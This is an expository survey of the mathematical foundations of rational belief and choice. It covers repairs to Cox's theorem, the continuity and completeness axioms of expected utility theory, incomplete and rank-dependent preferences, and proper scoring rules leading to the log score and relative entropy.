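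The same twelve-point counterexample refutes several later versions of Cox's theorem and, with slight changes, a 1973 theorem by Terrence Fine about comparisons of conditional probability. Halpern did not argue for abandoning probability, which has other justifications. He conjectured that all functions satisfying Cox's assumptions are in some sense close to probabilities, and the function in his own example differs from a probability by at most δ.

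### What the repairs assume instead

In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern withdrew one of his criticisms because Paul Snow had pointed out that Cox's 1946 article explicitly assumes associativity for all values, so Cox had not overlooked the problem. But Halpern thought this made matters worse, since a smooth associative F is already multiplication on another scale, whether or not it has anything to do with belief.

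Jeff Paris gave the only proof that Halpern considered both correct and rigorous. It adds a density assumption, which says that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, one can find a chain of statements whose plausibilities are as close to them as one likes. Continuity then extends associativity to all values. However, no finite domain satisfies the assumption, and Paris did not find it very appealing.

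Halpern surveyed the alternatives. To stay within one finite domain, one can assume that F is associative for all values and that S satisfies both of Cox's equations for all values. The second of these is

y S(x/y) = S(x) S(S(y)/S(x)),

which Halpern found hard to regard as natural. It is also unclear why anyone should care how F and S treat plausibilities that no statement has. One can instead enlarge the domain with irrelevant events, such as tosses of a fair coin, but then the theorem depends on beliefs about events that were of no interest. A further option is to apply the same F and S in every domain and to require density only across all the domains together.

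An example with an urn shows how this last option excludes the counterexample. Suppose that 11 of 19 equally likely balls are red, 5 of the red ones have stripes, and 3 of the striped ones also have a number. The plausibility that a striped red ball has a number is 3/5, that a red ball has stripes is 5/11, and that a ball is red is 11/19. This is the combination missing from the twelve points. A person who reasons about the urn with the same F must therefore give F(3/5, 5/19) and F(3/11, 11/19) the same value.

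Halpern concluded that all the sufficient sets of assumptions are rather strong and arguably not natural, although he had earlier called the requirement to use one rule everywhere perhaps the most reasonable of the assumptions. That requirement seems fair for a general theory of reasoning. It is much less compelling for someone with a single finite problem, and it still excludes people who distinguish only a few grades of belief, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely".

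Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, do not assume density, continuity or associativity. They begin with "plausible values" for unknown quantities, such as the temperature outside. The plausibility of a statement A is the plausible value of its indicator, which equals 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false. They assume that plausible values convert correctly between units, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. They also assume that, for a given A, the plausible value of the product of X and the indicator of A depends only on the plausible value of X given A.

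The product rule then follows in one step. If X has plausible value v given A, we can replace X by the known number v. Multiplying by v is a change of unit, so v times the indicator of A has a plausible value of v times the plausibility of A. Taking X to be the indicator of B gives the product rule for "A and B". The indicator of "not A" is 1 minus the indicator of A, which gives the rule for negation.

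The short proof is elegant, but its assumptions are close to its conclusion. The median is also a sensible best guess, and it converts correctly between units, yet it violates the assumption about indicators. Suppose that A has probability 0.6 and that two prizes are paid only if A is true. Given A, the first prize is certain to be 10, and the second is 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Both have a median of 10 given A. When we don't know whether A is true, the first still has a median of 10, but the second has a median of 0, since it pays only 36% of the time. The proof therefore requires a person to accept from the start that plausible values behave like averages.

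Knuth and Skilling (2018), in *Foundations of Inference*, start from "or" instead of "and". They assume that joining mutually exclusive statements is associative and that adding the same alternative to two statements preserves their order. They then assign values much as one marks a ruler. If one basic statement has the value 1, r equally plausible ones joined together can have the value r. If three statements of another kind match five of the first, each of the three gets the value 5/3. This way of assigning values gives the sum rule, and the associativity of chains of implication then gives the product rule. The derivation uses neither negation nor continuity.

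Instead of assuming continuity, Knuth and Skilling allow arbitrarily many basic statements of arbitrarily many kinds. They regard this as harmless because the number is always finite, and they argue that practical inference cannot require continuity, since no finite system could reveal it. But Halpern's twelve-point domain does not supply the extra statements, so they too assume that the domain is rich enough.

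### Plausibility as an extension of logic

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, drops density and does not assume that plausibilities are numbers, or even that any two of them are comparable. He asks how to extend ordinary logic from certainty to degrees of plausibility, and imposes four requirements:

- Logically equivalent statements are interchangeable.
- Introducing a new symbol by definition does not affect statements that do not use it.
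- Adding unrelated information to the premise changes nothing.
- If the premise implies that B is true whenever A is, but not the reverse, then B is strictly more plausible than A.

The first two requirements let us translate any problem into an urn with n possibilities, m of which make the statement true. The third makes the answer depend only on m/n, and the fourth ensures that different fractions give different answers. The plausibility of A is therefore the fraction of the premise's allowed cases in which A is true. If all we know is "A or B", three cases are possible and A is true in two of them, so its probability is 2/3.

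Van Horn replies to Halpern that the counterexample relies on a separate plausibility function for each domain, whereas logic has one consequence relation for all domains. He also derives the infinitely many grades of belief that other versions assume. Under the fourth requirement, n statements, each strictly weaker than the one before, must have n different plausibilities, and n can be arbitrarily large.

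The drawback is that the premise has to contain everything relevant, and that all cases it allows count equally. Joseph Bertrand's puzzle of the three boxes shows how the choice of cases can change the answer. Each box has two drawers. One box holds two gold coins, one holds two silver coins, and one holds one of each, but you don't know the order of the boxes. You open a drawer of the second box and find gold. The probability that its other drawer also holds gold is 2/3. Listing only the cases for this box, gold or silver in the other drawer, wrongly suggests 1/2. Listing the possible contents of the other boxes as well gives six cases, and the other drawer holds gold in four of them.

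Rudolf Carnap rejected equal weights for all cases because they make learning from experience impossible. Under equal weights, the next raven is black with probability 1/2 no matter how many earlier ones were black. Van Horn answers that Carnap left background information out of the premise. If one adds a hidden proportion of black ravens and statements linking it to the individual birds, past observations do affect the prediction. However, logic alone doesn't determine which hidden quantities to add or how finely to divide them. The theorem fixes the probabilities only once the premise is complete, so much of the disagreement about prior probabilities becomes disagreement about which premise to choose.

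### One number for every statement

All of these versions except Van Horn's assume that the plausibility of a statement is a single real number. Any two real numbers can be compared, so any two beliefs must be comparable too. Halpern calls this a strong assumption, and it resembles the completeness axiom for preferences.

Cox's theorem assumes that a single real number represents the plausibility of each proposition. This excludes imprecise probabilities, which describe a belief by a range or a set of probabilities. The range for heads might be very narrow for a coin that has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, but it might run from 0.2 to 0.8 for a bent coin that nobody has tossed. The plausibility of heads on the bent coin could then not be compared with that of an event with a known probability of 0.6. Assigning heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins would conceal the difference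 between their ranges.

Dempster–Shafer belief functions measure how far the evidence supports a statement, and they can leave some belief uncommitted. If there is no evidence about tomorrow's weather, "rain" and "no rain" can both have degree 0. Conclusive evidence against rain leaves "rain" at 0 and raises "no rain" to 1. So the degree of belief in a statement does not determine the degree of belief in its negation, which violates Cox's first axiom. Van Horn reports that Glenn Shafer objected to this axiom, to the use of real numbers and to the rule for conjunction. Someone who uses belief functions can agree that Cox's proof is valid, but it gives them no reason to switch to probability because belief functions don't satisfy its assumptions.

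Van Horn reports Mark Colyvan's objection that Cox's theorem presupposes the law of excluded middle, by which "A or not A" is always true. This law does not hold in general in intuitionistic logic, and neither does the step from "not not A" to A, which Cox used for S(S(x)) = x. Van Horn responds by limiting his claim to classical logic.

Defenders have better answers to the objection about numbers. Cox claimed only that it is natural to suppose that plausibility can be measured "under some conditions at least", since everyone finds some inferences more convincing than others. Dupré and Tipler add that scientists and engineers must choose values for unknown quantities from limited information. This is a practical reason to use single numbers, but it does not show that an honest description of a person's beliefs must consist of them.

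Single probabilities can also reflect how much evidence there is, through how they change with new data. Suppose each coin lands heads ten times in a row. The probability of another head stays very close to 1/2 for the well-tested coin, but rises to 11/12 for the bent coin if every bias was treated as equally likely at first. This answers the complaint that 1/2 hides the difference between the coins, but a defender of ranges can still ask what justified treating every bias as equally likely.

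Van Horn's theorem derives comparability instead of assuming it. However, his first two requirements already make a statement exactly as plausible as its negation whenever exchanging the two leaves the premise unchanged. People who use ranges to express ignorance reject this symmetry, so they must either reject one of his requirements or deny that a list of statements can contain all their evidence, a question Van Horn leaves open.

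## Expected utility and the work done by continuity and completeness

The assumption that any two beliefs are comparable has a counterpart in the theory of choice. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The preferences are between lotteries, which yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. In their usual modern form, the axioms are:

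- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A with C is at least as good as a mixture of B with C in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of them is worse than B.

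"Better" here means only "preferred by the agent." Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence among their axioms. Edmond Malinvaud pointed out in 1952 that they had assumed it implicitly, because their notation treated equally good options as identical.

### Building the utility function

Suppose the possible outcomes are a holiday, a bicycle, a book and no prize, in that order of preference. We can assign the holiday a utility of 1 and no prize a utility of 0.

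Between two lotteries that offer only the holiday or nothing, the agent prefers the one with the higher chance of the holiday. For example, suppose one lottery gives a 90% chance of the holiday and the other gives a 50% chance. Both include a 50% chance of the holiday and a 10% chance of nothing. They differ only in the remaining 40%, where the first gives the holiday and the second gives nothing, so independence implies that the agent prefers the first.

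Next we find the chance of the holiday that is exactly as good as the bicycle. Low chances are worse than the bicycle and high chances are better, so there is a cutoff between them, say at 60%. If a 60% chance were better than the bicycle, then by continuity a slightly lower chance would also be better, so the cutoff would be below 60%. If it were worse, then a slightly higher chance would also be worse, so the cutoff would be above 60%. By completeness, the only other possibility is indifference, so the bicycle gets a utility of 0.6.

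Suppose the book is as good as a 10% chance of the holiday, so its utility is 0.1. Independence lets us replace any prize in a lottery with an equally good lottery. A coin flip between the bicycle and the book is therefore as good as a coin flip between a 60% chance and a 10% chance of the holiday. This is a 35% chance of the holiday, and 0.35 is the average of the two utilities, 0.6 and 0.1. The same replacement works for every lottery, so the agent ranks lotteries by their average utility.

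If we had started with utilities of 20 and 40 instead of 0 and 1, the book would have had a utility of 22 and the bicycle 32. The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale. Calling the bicycle six times as good as the book is therefore meaningless, but the step from the book to the bicycle is 1.25 times the step from the bicycle to the holiday on every scale.

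These numbers summarize choices between lotteries. Someone might be indifferent between $40 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing, which puts the utility of $40 halfway between the utilities of $0 and $100. The theorem does not show whether this person gets less out of each extra dollar or dislikes risk. Habits or rules of thumb could produce the same choices without any calculation. So could maximizing the geometric average of e^u, where u is utility, because that average equals e raised to the power of expected utility.

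### Outcomes that no small gain can outweigh

Without transitivity, no assignment of one number to each lottery can represent the agent's preferences, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. Removing any one of the other three axioms is more interesting, because a definite theory remains.

Suppose that a person compares lotteries first by the probability of survival, and considers money only if these probabilities are equal. These preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, but they violate continuity. The person prefers being alive with $100 to being alive with nothing, and prefers being alive with nothing to being dead. A lottery between being alive with $100 and being dead is worse than being alive with nothing if it carries any chance of death, however small, and better if it carries none. The construction of the utility function therefore fails, because it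 requires a probability at which the lottery and being alive with nothing are equally good.

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that if one drops continuity but keeps the other axioms, and there are finitely many outcomes, each outcome gets a list of utilities instead of a single one. The agent compares lotteries by the average of the first entry, breaks ties by the average of the second, and so on. Such preferences are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words in the same way, letter by letter. *Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) uses utilities of this kind to extend a theorem about combining individual preferences into social ones.

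People who drive to a restaurant accept a slightly higher risk of death for a better meal, so hardly anyone seems to have lexicographic preferences about survival. Some philosophers still find it intuitive that no small gain can justify any risk of a catastrophe. Stefánsson argues in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that this intuition conflicts with a much weaker requirement, "continuity for easy cases", if the agent aims to maximize something continuous such as lifetime income. This requirement is only that small gains can compensate for risks of small losses.

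A simple case illustrates the conflict. Suppose lifetime income has levels from 0 (destitution) to 1,000, and each level in between is as good as a coin flip between the levels just above and below it. If there are only levels 0 to 3, level 2 is as good as a coin flip between levels 3 and 1, and level 1 is as good as a coin flip between levels 2 and 0. Replacing level 1 with its equivalent makes level 2 as good as a lottery with a 1/2 chance of level 3, a 1/4 chance of level 2 and a 1/4 chance of level 0. Independence allows us to remove the chance of level 2 from this lottery, so level 2 is as good as a 2/3 chance of level 3 and a 1/3 chance of level 0. With all the levels, the same procedure makes level 999 as good as a 99.9% chance of level 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of destitution.

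So a person who accepts these coin flips and independence must accept a risk of destitution for a gain of one level. Larry Temkin used a similar argument in 2001 to question continuity. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* finds a flaw in his proof and gives a better one, but notes that the principle of replacing options by equally good ones is notoriously controversial. The argument also needs a chain of small steps to the catastrophe. Income provides such a chain, but it is less obvious that one connects being alive to being dead.

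### Preferential gaps

Suppose a student has no preference between a career in law and a career in teaching. Raising the teaching salary by $1,000 makes teaching better than it was, but the student may still have no preference between it and law. If so, the student wasn't indifferent at the start, because transitivity would then make the better-paid teaching job preferable to law. A lack of preference that remains after a small improvement to one of the options is called a preferential gap. Two options are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is, a possibility that completeness rules out.

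Von Neumann and Morgenstern called completeness "very dubious" as an idealization. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) also quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who thought all the axioms were unrealistic descriptions of people but singled out completeness as "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed the first systematic alternative. It showed that one can still find a utility function that gives the preferred lottery a higher expected utility whenever the agent prefers one lottery to another. But a lottery can also have a higher expected utility when the agent doesn't rank the two, so one can't tell from expected utilities alone whether the agent prefers one to the other.

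Without completeness, a set of utility functions can still represent preferences. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its average utility is at least as high under every function in the set. For example, a student may be torn between two utility functions for careers, one that emphasizes income and one that emphasizes helping people.

| Option | Utility with emphasis on income | Utility with emphasis on helping |
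|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 4 |
| Teaching | 6 | 8 |
| Better-paid teaching | 7 | 9 |
| Civil service | 7 | 5 |
| Coin flip between law and teaching | 8 | 6 |

Better-paid teaching ranks above teaching under both functions, but neither kind of teaching is comparable with law. The coin flip is better than the civil service, even though neither law nor teaching is better than the civil service on its own. So the student can rank some lotteries despite having incomplete preferences.

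*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proves that the standard axioms other than completeness, with a stronger continuity condition than usual, lead to such a set of utility functions. The proof assumes that the prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does. The set is unique, apart from changes that don't affect the preferences. For instance, adding the average of the student's two functions changes nothing, because whenever both functions rank two lotteries the same way, so does their average. This theorem seems at least as good a claim about what is canonical as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which it includes as the case where one function is enough.

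### Weaker forms of independence

One can compute expected utility by starting from the worst prize and adding up improvements. If x₁ is the worst prize, x₂ the next worst and so on, the expected utility is

u(x₁) + p₂[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + p₃[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + ...,

where pᵢ is the probability of getting at least xᵢ. John Quiggin proposed in 1982 to replace each pᵢ by r(pᵢ), where r is an increasing function with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. This is rank-dependent utility, since the weight of a prize now depends on its rank among the prizes as well as on its probability. If r(p) is p, it is expected utility.

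Suppose that r(p) = p² and that the holiday, the bicycle and nothing have utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. With probability 50%, you get a fixed prize. For the other 50%, you choose between the bicycle and a lottery that gives the holiday with probability 80% and otherwise nothing.

If the fixed prize is also the bicycle, choosing the bicycle guarantees it, which is worth 0.6. The alternative gives at least the bicycle with probability 0.9 and the holiday with probability 0.4, so it is worth 0.81 × 0.6 + 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.55. If the fixed prize is nothing, choosing the bicycle is worth 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 and the alternative is worth 0.16. So the preferred choice changes with the fixed prize, which independence forbids. Many people choose this way, as Maurice Allais argued in 1953.

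Quiggin meant to describe how people choose. Lara Buchak argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that choosing this way, which she calls maximizing risk-weighted expected utility, can also be rational. On her view, r expresses how much the agent is willing to risk a bad result for the chance of a better one, and the instruction to pursue one's ends doesn't determine how much to risk. Defenders of independence answer that the fixed prize and the chosen one never occur together, so neither can make the other more or less attractive. Money-pump arguments try to show that agents who violate independence can be led to lose money.

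Under risk-weighted utility, the bicycle's utility no longer equals the chance of the holiday that is as good as the bicycle. That chance is about 77%, because its square is the bicycle's utility, 0.6. This theory separates utility from attitude to risk, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms combine them in a single function. Whether that function is the canonical measure of value under risk therefore depends mainly on the independence axiom.

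### Why continuity is not merely technical

No finite set of choices can refute continuity on its own. Suppose a person turns down $100 at a one-in-a-million risk of death, and then at a one-in-a-billion risk. Continuity requires only that some risk be small enough to accept, and there are always smaller risks left to test. Transitivity, by contrast, can be refuted by three choices. This difference helps explain why authors often introduce continuity without discussion.

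But an assumption that no observations can refute on its own may be refutable in combination with others. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, give the example of someone whose options are all the nonnegative numbers and who chooses 1 over 0, 2 over 1 and 0 over 2. If this person is never indifferent between different numbers, the three choices refute continuity, because a continuous preference without indifference must be transitive.

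Continuity can also imply completeness, as Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved. His theorem concerns a transitive preference relation with at least one strict preference, on a connected space of options. A space is connected if one cannot divide it into two nonempty open parts that do not overlap. The set of all lotteries over a given list of prizes is connected. As Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, state the theorem, the preference relation must be complete if two conditions hold for every option x:

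- The options at least as good as x form a closed set, and so do the options that x is at least as good as.
- The options better than x form an open set, and so do the options worse than x.

Closedness means that if each lottery in a convergent sequence is at least as good as x, then so is the limit of the sequence. Openness means that a strict preference still holds after any sufficiently small change. Both conditions seem mild.

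To see why they rule out gaps, suppose that the student cannot compare law and teaching but prefers a career in music to both. Start with music for certain and gradually shift probability from music to teaching. The lottery is better than both law and teaching at first, but it ends as teaching itself, which is not better than both. By openness, there is a first point at which the lottery is not better than both. The lotteries just before this point were better than both, so by closedness the lottery at this point is at least as good as both. Since it is not better than both, it must be exactly as good as one of them. That career is then at least as good as the other, so the student can compare the two after all.

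The same argument works with an option worse than both careers. Schmeidler's proof shows that if any option in the space is strictly preferred to another, then for any two incomparable options, some third option is better than both or worse than both.

Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, stated a version for lotteries over a finite set of prizes. He assumed that preferences are transitive, satisfy independence and include at least one strict preference, and considered three further axioms:

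- Mixture continuity: for all lotteries p, q and r, the set of numbers α between 0 and 1 for which αp + (1 − α)q is at least as good as r is closed.
- An Archimedean axiom: if p is better than q, then for every lottery r there is some α strictly between 0 and 1 for which αp + (1 − α)r is better than q.
- Completeness.

Any two of these imply the third. The two continuity axioms concern only mixtures along a line, but independence extends them to the closed and open sets in Schmeidler's theorem.

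The exact form of the Archimedean axiom matters. The continuity axiom at the start of this section concerns only a third lottery that is worse than q, whereas Dubra's also covers one that is incomparable with q. *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* (McCarthy and Mikkola, 2017) extends Dubra's result to infinitely many prizes and shows that the weaker form is not quite enough to guarantee completeness. In its counterexample, each option has two coordinates. One option is at least as good as another if its first coordinate is at least as high and its second is the same, and options with different second coordinates are incomparable. No option in this example is better than two incomparable ones, but a student who cannot rank two careers can easily imagine a third that is better than both. Even the weaker axiom, together with mixture continuity, rules out gaps of that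 realistic kind.

The conflict does not depend on independence. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık, 2018) drops independence and weakens transitivity, and the two continuity axioms still imply that preferences are complete and fully transitive. Any theory of incomplete preferences must therefore violate at least one of the continuity axioms. The paper calls preferences fragile if they violate the Archimedean axiom and flimsy if they violate mixture continuity.

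The student example illustrates both. Suppose music has a utility of 12 with the emphasis on income and 10 with the emphasis on helping. When the probability of teaching is 1/3, the lottery between music and teaching has averages of 10 and 9.33, while law has 10 and 4. Under the unanimity rule, the student prefers the lottery to law because it is equal on one measure and higher on the other. But any further shift toward teaching brings the first average below 10 and removes the preference, so the preference is fragile. Suppose instead that the student prefers a lottery only if it is strictly higher on both measures. The preference over law then holds for every probability of teaching below 1/3 and disappears exactly at 1/3, so it is flimsy.

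Someone who accepts both continuity axioms as harmless has therefore already accepted completeness. This is easy to miss in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory because the two axioms are equivalent given completeness and independence, so a textbook can use whichever is more convenient. Their theorem openly assumes completeness rather than deriving it from continuity. The problem arises for people who want to drop completeness and keep everything else.

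Aumann found the two axioms equally plausible and saw no reason to prefer either. McCarthy and Mikkola call their result an impossibility theorem and list several possible responses, including a new argument for completeness and one against independence. Another response is to change how one defines weak preference in terms of strict preference. Giarlotta and Watson report that Edi Karni did this in 2011 to reconcile incomplete preferences with all the continuity conditions.

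The new argument for completeness seems weak. In the example, giving up one of the continuity axioms changes the student's preferences only at a probability of exactly 1/3 or immediately next to it, and few people have firm views about that. Keeping both axioms would require the student to rank law against teaching, and against every slightly better or worse version of teaching.

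## The logarithmic score, relative entropy and cross-entropy training

A weather forecaster who maximizes expected reward will report honest probabilities only if no other report has a higher expected reward. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability of rain is 70% and reports q. If the penalty is 1 − q when it rains and q when it stays dry, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, so the best report is 100%. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists this absolute loss alongside the squared loss, which is (1 − q)² when it rains and q² when it stays dry. The expected squared loss is lowest at q = 0.7. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting the probabilities one believes is the only way to get the best expected score.

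The strictly proper rules that matter most here are the logarithmic score, or log score, and the Brier score. The log score is the surprise of the outcome that occurred, −log q, where q is the probability the forecast gave it. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome's forecast probability and its result, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. Both are losses, so lower is better.

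There are many other strictly proper scoring rules. The computer scientist John McCarthy characterized proper scoring rules in 1956, and Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalized his result with convex analysis. For a fixed report q, the expected loss is a linear function of the true probabilities p, so its graph is a plane. Let H(p) be the expected loss of an honest report. A rule is strictly proper when the plane for each report q touches the graph of H at p = q and lies above it everywhere else. H is then strictly concave, like a dome, and the scoring rule consists of its tangent planes. Conversely, the tangent planes of any smooth, strictly concave function define a strictly proper rule. Taking H to be Shannon entropy gives the log score, and taking H to be 1 − Σ pᵢ², the Tsallis entropy of order 2, gives the Brier score.

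### Why locality leads to the logarithm

A scoring rule is local if the loss depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Write f(q) for this loss, and suppose that three outcomes have true probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Starting from the honest forecast, move a tiny amount ε of probability from the second outcome to the first. The expected loss changes by about

ε [p₁ f′(p₁) − p₂ f′(p₂)].

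If honesty is optimal, this change must be zero, so p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂). The third outcome can take up the remaining probability, so the equation holds for any two positive numbers whose sum is less than 1. Two numbers with a larger sum, such as 0.7 and 0.8, can each be paired with a small number such as 0.1, so p f′(p) has the same value at both. Therefore p f′(p) is constant for p between 0 and 1, and f(p) = −c log p if a certain and correct forecast has zero loss.

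With only two outcomes, the same step gives p f′(p) = (1 − p) f′(1 − p). This relates the value of f′ at 0.2 to its value at 0.8, but not to its value at 0.3. Any positive, continuous function h with h(p) = h(1 − p) therefore gives a strictly proper rule when f′(p) = −h(p)/p. A constant h gives the log score, and h(p) = 2p(1 − p) gives the squared loss. Locality excludes nothing in this case because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other.

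McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, credits the theorem for differentiable f to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and proves it without assuming differentiability. The theorem therefore depends on locality, not smoothness. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, connected the log score with the design of experiments. A scientist who chooses the experiment with the highest expected information is maximizing expected utility, given a suitable constraint on the utility function.

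### Should a score ignore the outcomes that did not happen?

Suppose one forecast gives three outcomes the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), another gives (0.48, 0.26, 0.26), and the first outcome occurs. The log score ranks the first forecast higher, with a loss of 1 bit against 1.06 bits. The Brier score ranks the second higher, with a loss of 0.406 against 0.50. Many people would probably agree with the Brier score, since the first forecast gave a false outcome the same probability as the true one.

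McCutcheon defends the log score by comparing accuracy with evidence. If the two forecasts are rival theories that we initially consider equally credible, Bayes' rule raises our credence in the first to 51% after the first outcome. The calculation uses only the probabilities the theories gave that outcome, 0.5 and 0.48. It would be odd to call the second theory more accurate on an observation that makes the first more credible.

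He also describes an experiment in stages. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and, if it lands tails, rolls a die of unknown bias. The outcomes are heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six. Amy's probabilities are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and Beatrice's are (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). If the coin lands heads, the Brier loss is 0.14 for Amy and 0.135 for Beatrice. They agreed about the coin, so the difference comes entirely from their opinions about the die, which nobody rolled.

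In 1998, James Joyce proposed a condition that conflicts with locality, requiring the midpoint of two different but equally inaccurate forecasts to be more accurate than either. Beatrice's forecast is the midpoint of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so under this condition it should score better than both when the coin lands heads. Joyce argued partly that a random change to someone's beliefs, as likely to lead away from the truth as toward it, should not count as harmless. McCutcheon replies that shifting probability between two false outcomes leads neither toward the truth nor away from it.

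This reply is convincing for the coin and the die, but not when some wrong outcomes are closer to the truth than others. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20 °C. A forecast of "20 or 21, equally likely" seems better than "20 or 35, equally likely", but both have a log loss of one bit and their Brier losses are equal. The energy score is the expected distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the expected distance between two such draws. It is 0.25 for the first forecast and 3.75 for the second, where lower is better. So whether a score should be local depends on whether it is meant to measure support for a theory or the usefulness of a forecast.

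*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) interprets the log score as the utility of a bettor who values money logarithmically. Such a bettor divides all their money among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Suppose two of these bettors start with the same amount and face the same odds. If one gave the winning outcome 50% and the other gave it 25%, the first ends up with twice as much money. Over repeated bets, each bit of difference in their total log losses corresponds to another factor of two.

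### Selten's axioms and a wider kind of locality

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, gave four axioms that only the Brier score satisfies, up to a positive linear transformation:

- The score treats all outcomes alike.
- Adding an impossible outcome to the list changes nothing.
- The rule is strictly proper.
- The expected loss from using p when r is true equals the expected loss from using r when p is true.

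The log score satisfies the first three axioms, so choosing between the two rules means choosing between locality and the fourth axiom, which Selten called neutrality. Neutrality implies that the slopes of the dome H change at a constant rate, so H is quadratic. Leonard Savage had already proved in 1971 that only the quadratic score has symmetric losses.

The evidence for rival theories is often not symmetric, even though neutrality seems fair between them. Suppose that on one theory a coin is fair, and on another it always lands heads. If the coin always lands heads, the first theory has an excess log loss of one bit per toss. If the coin is fair, the second theory has an infinite expected loss, because a single tail refutes it, whereas no run of heads conclusively refutes the first. The excess Brier loss is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

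Selten also complained, in a passage McCutcheon quotes, that under the log score, giving probability zero to something very improbable is "an unforgivable sin". Theories rarely justify choosing 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰, but if the event occurs, the choice changes the score by 16.6 bits. McCutcheon answers that the penalty is only about 40 bits even when the outcome had a reported probability of one in a trillion. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵, reporting 10⁻¹⁰ lowers the score by just 0.00015 bits per forecast on average. Selten's worry is reasonable in a small sample, though, because one such event would outweigh an advantage of 0.01 bits on each of 1,000 other forecasts, which adds up to 10 bits. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* also counts the infinite penalty for giving probability zero to an event that occurs as a drawback for training people to forecast.

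Neither the Brier score nor the log score suits every purpose. One proposal for updating beliefs is to choose, among the probabilities that fit the new evidence, those with the lowest expected loss according to one's old probabilities. *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020) notes that the Brier score then fails to give the usual Bayesian answer. If the old probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the third outcome is ruled out, Bayes' rule gives the other two (0.625, 0.375). Minimizing the expected Brier loss gives them (0.6, 0.4), because it adds the same amount to each. The log score gives no answer, since every candidate has infinite expected loss for assigning zero to an outcome whose old probability was 0.2.

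For continuous quantities, locality itself has more than one reasonable definition. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, allow a score to depend on the probability density at the outcome and on a fixed number m of its derivatives there. With m = 0 the log score is the only proper rule, but they found a large class of others for every even m from 2 upward, and none for odd m. The best-known example uses the first two derivatives of the density q:

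S = q″/q − ½(q′/q)².

Multiplying q by a constant leaves this score unchanged, which is useful when one knows the shape of a density but cannot easily compute the constant that makes its total probability 1. Parry and colleagues give the example of an instrument that keeps each normally distributed measurement x with a known probability k(x). Estimating the mean with the log score then usually requires numerical methods, but this score gives an explicit formula. A density at a point is already a limit taken over smaller and smaller intervals around it, so it seems somewhat arbitrary to let a score depend on the density's value there but not on its slope.

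### Relative entropy

The expected log loss of a forecast q exceeds that of an honest forecast p by

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It also measures waste in coding. Shannon's codes of lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 are ideal for letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the four letters are in fact equally common, these codes average 2.25 digits per letter instead of 2, and D is 0.25 bits.

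Every proper score defines a Bregman divergence, which is the extra expected loss from reporting q when p is true. For the Brier score, it is the sum of the squared differences between p and q. Another large class, the f-divergences, have the form Σ qᵢ φ(pᵢ/qᵢ), with φ convex and φ(1) = 0. They all satisfy the data processing inequality, which means that transforming the data without knowing which distribution produced them never makes the two distributions easier to tell apart.

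The Brier divergence violates this condition. Suppose that p assigns probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to dry weather, light rain and heavy rain, and q assigns (0.1, 0.45, 0.45). The Brier divergence is 0.24. If we merge the two kinds of rain, it rises to 0.32, although we have only discarded information. Relative entropy stays at 0.737 bits because the kind of rain did not help to distinguish p from q.

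Only relative entropy, up to a constant factor, is both an f-divergence and a Bregman divergence. The proof for smooth φ resembles the one for the log score. If we hold q fixed and shift probability in p between the first two outcomes, the curvature of the f-divergence is

φ″(p₁/q₁)/q₁ + φ″(p₂/q₂)/q₂.

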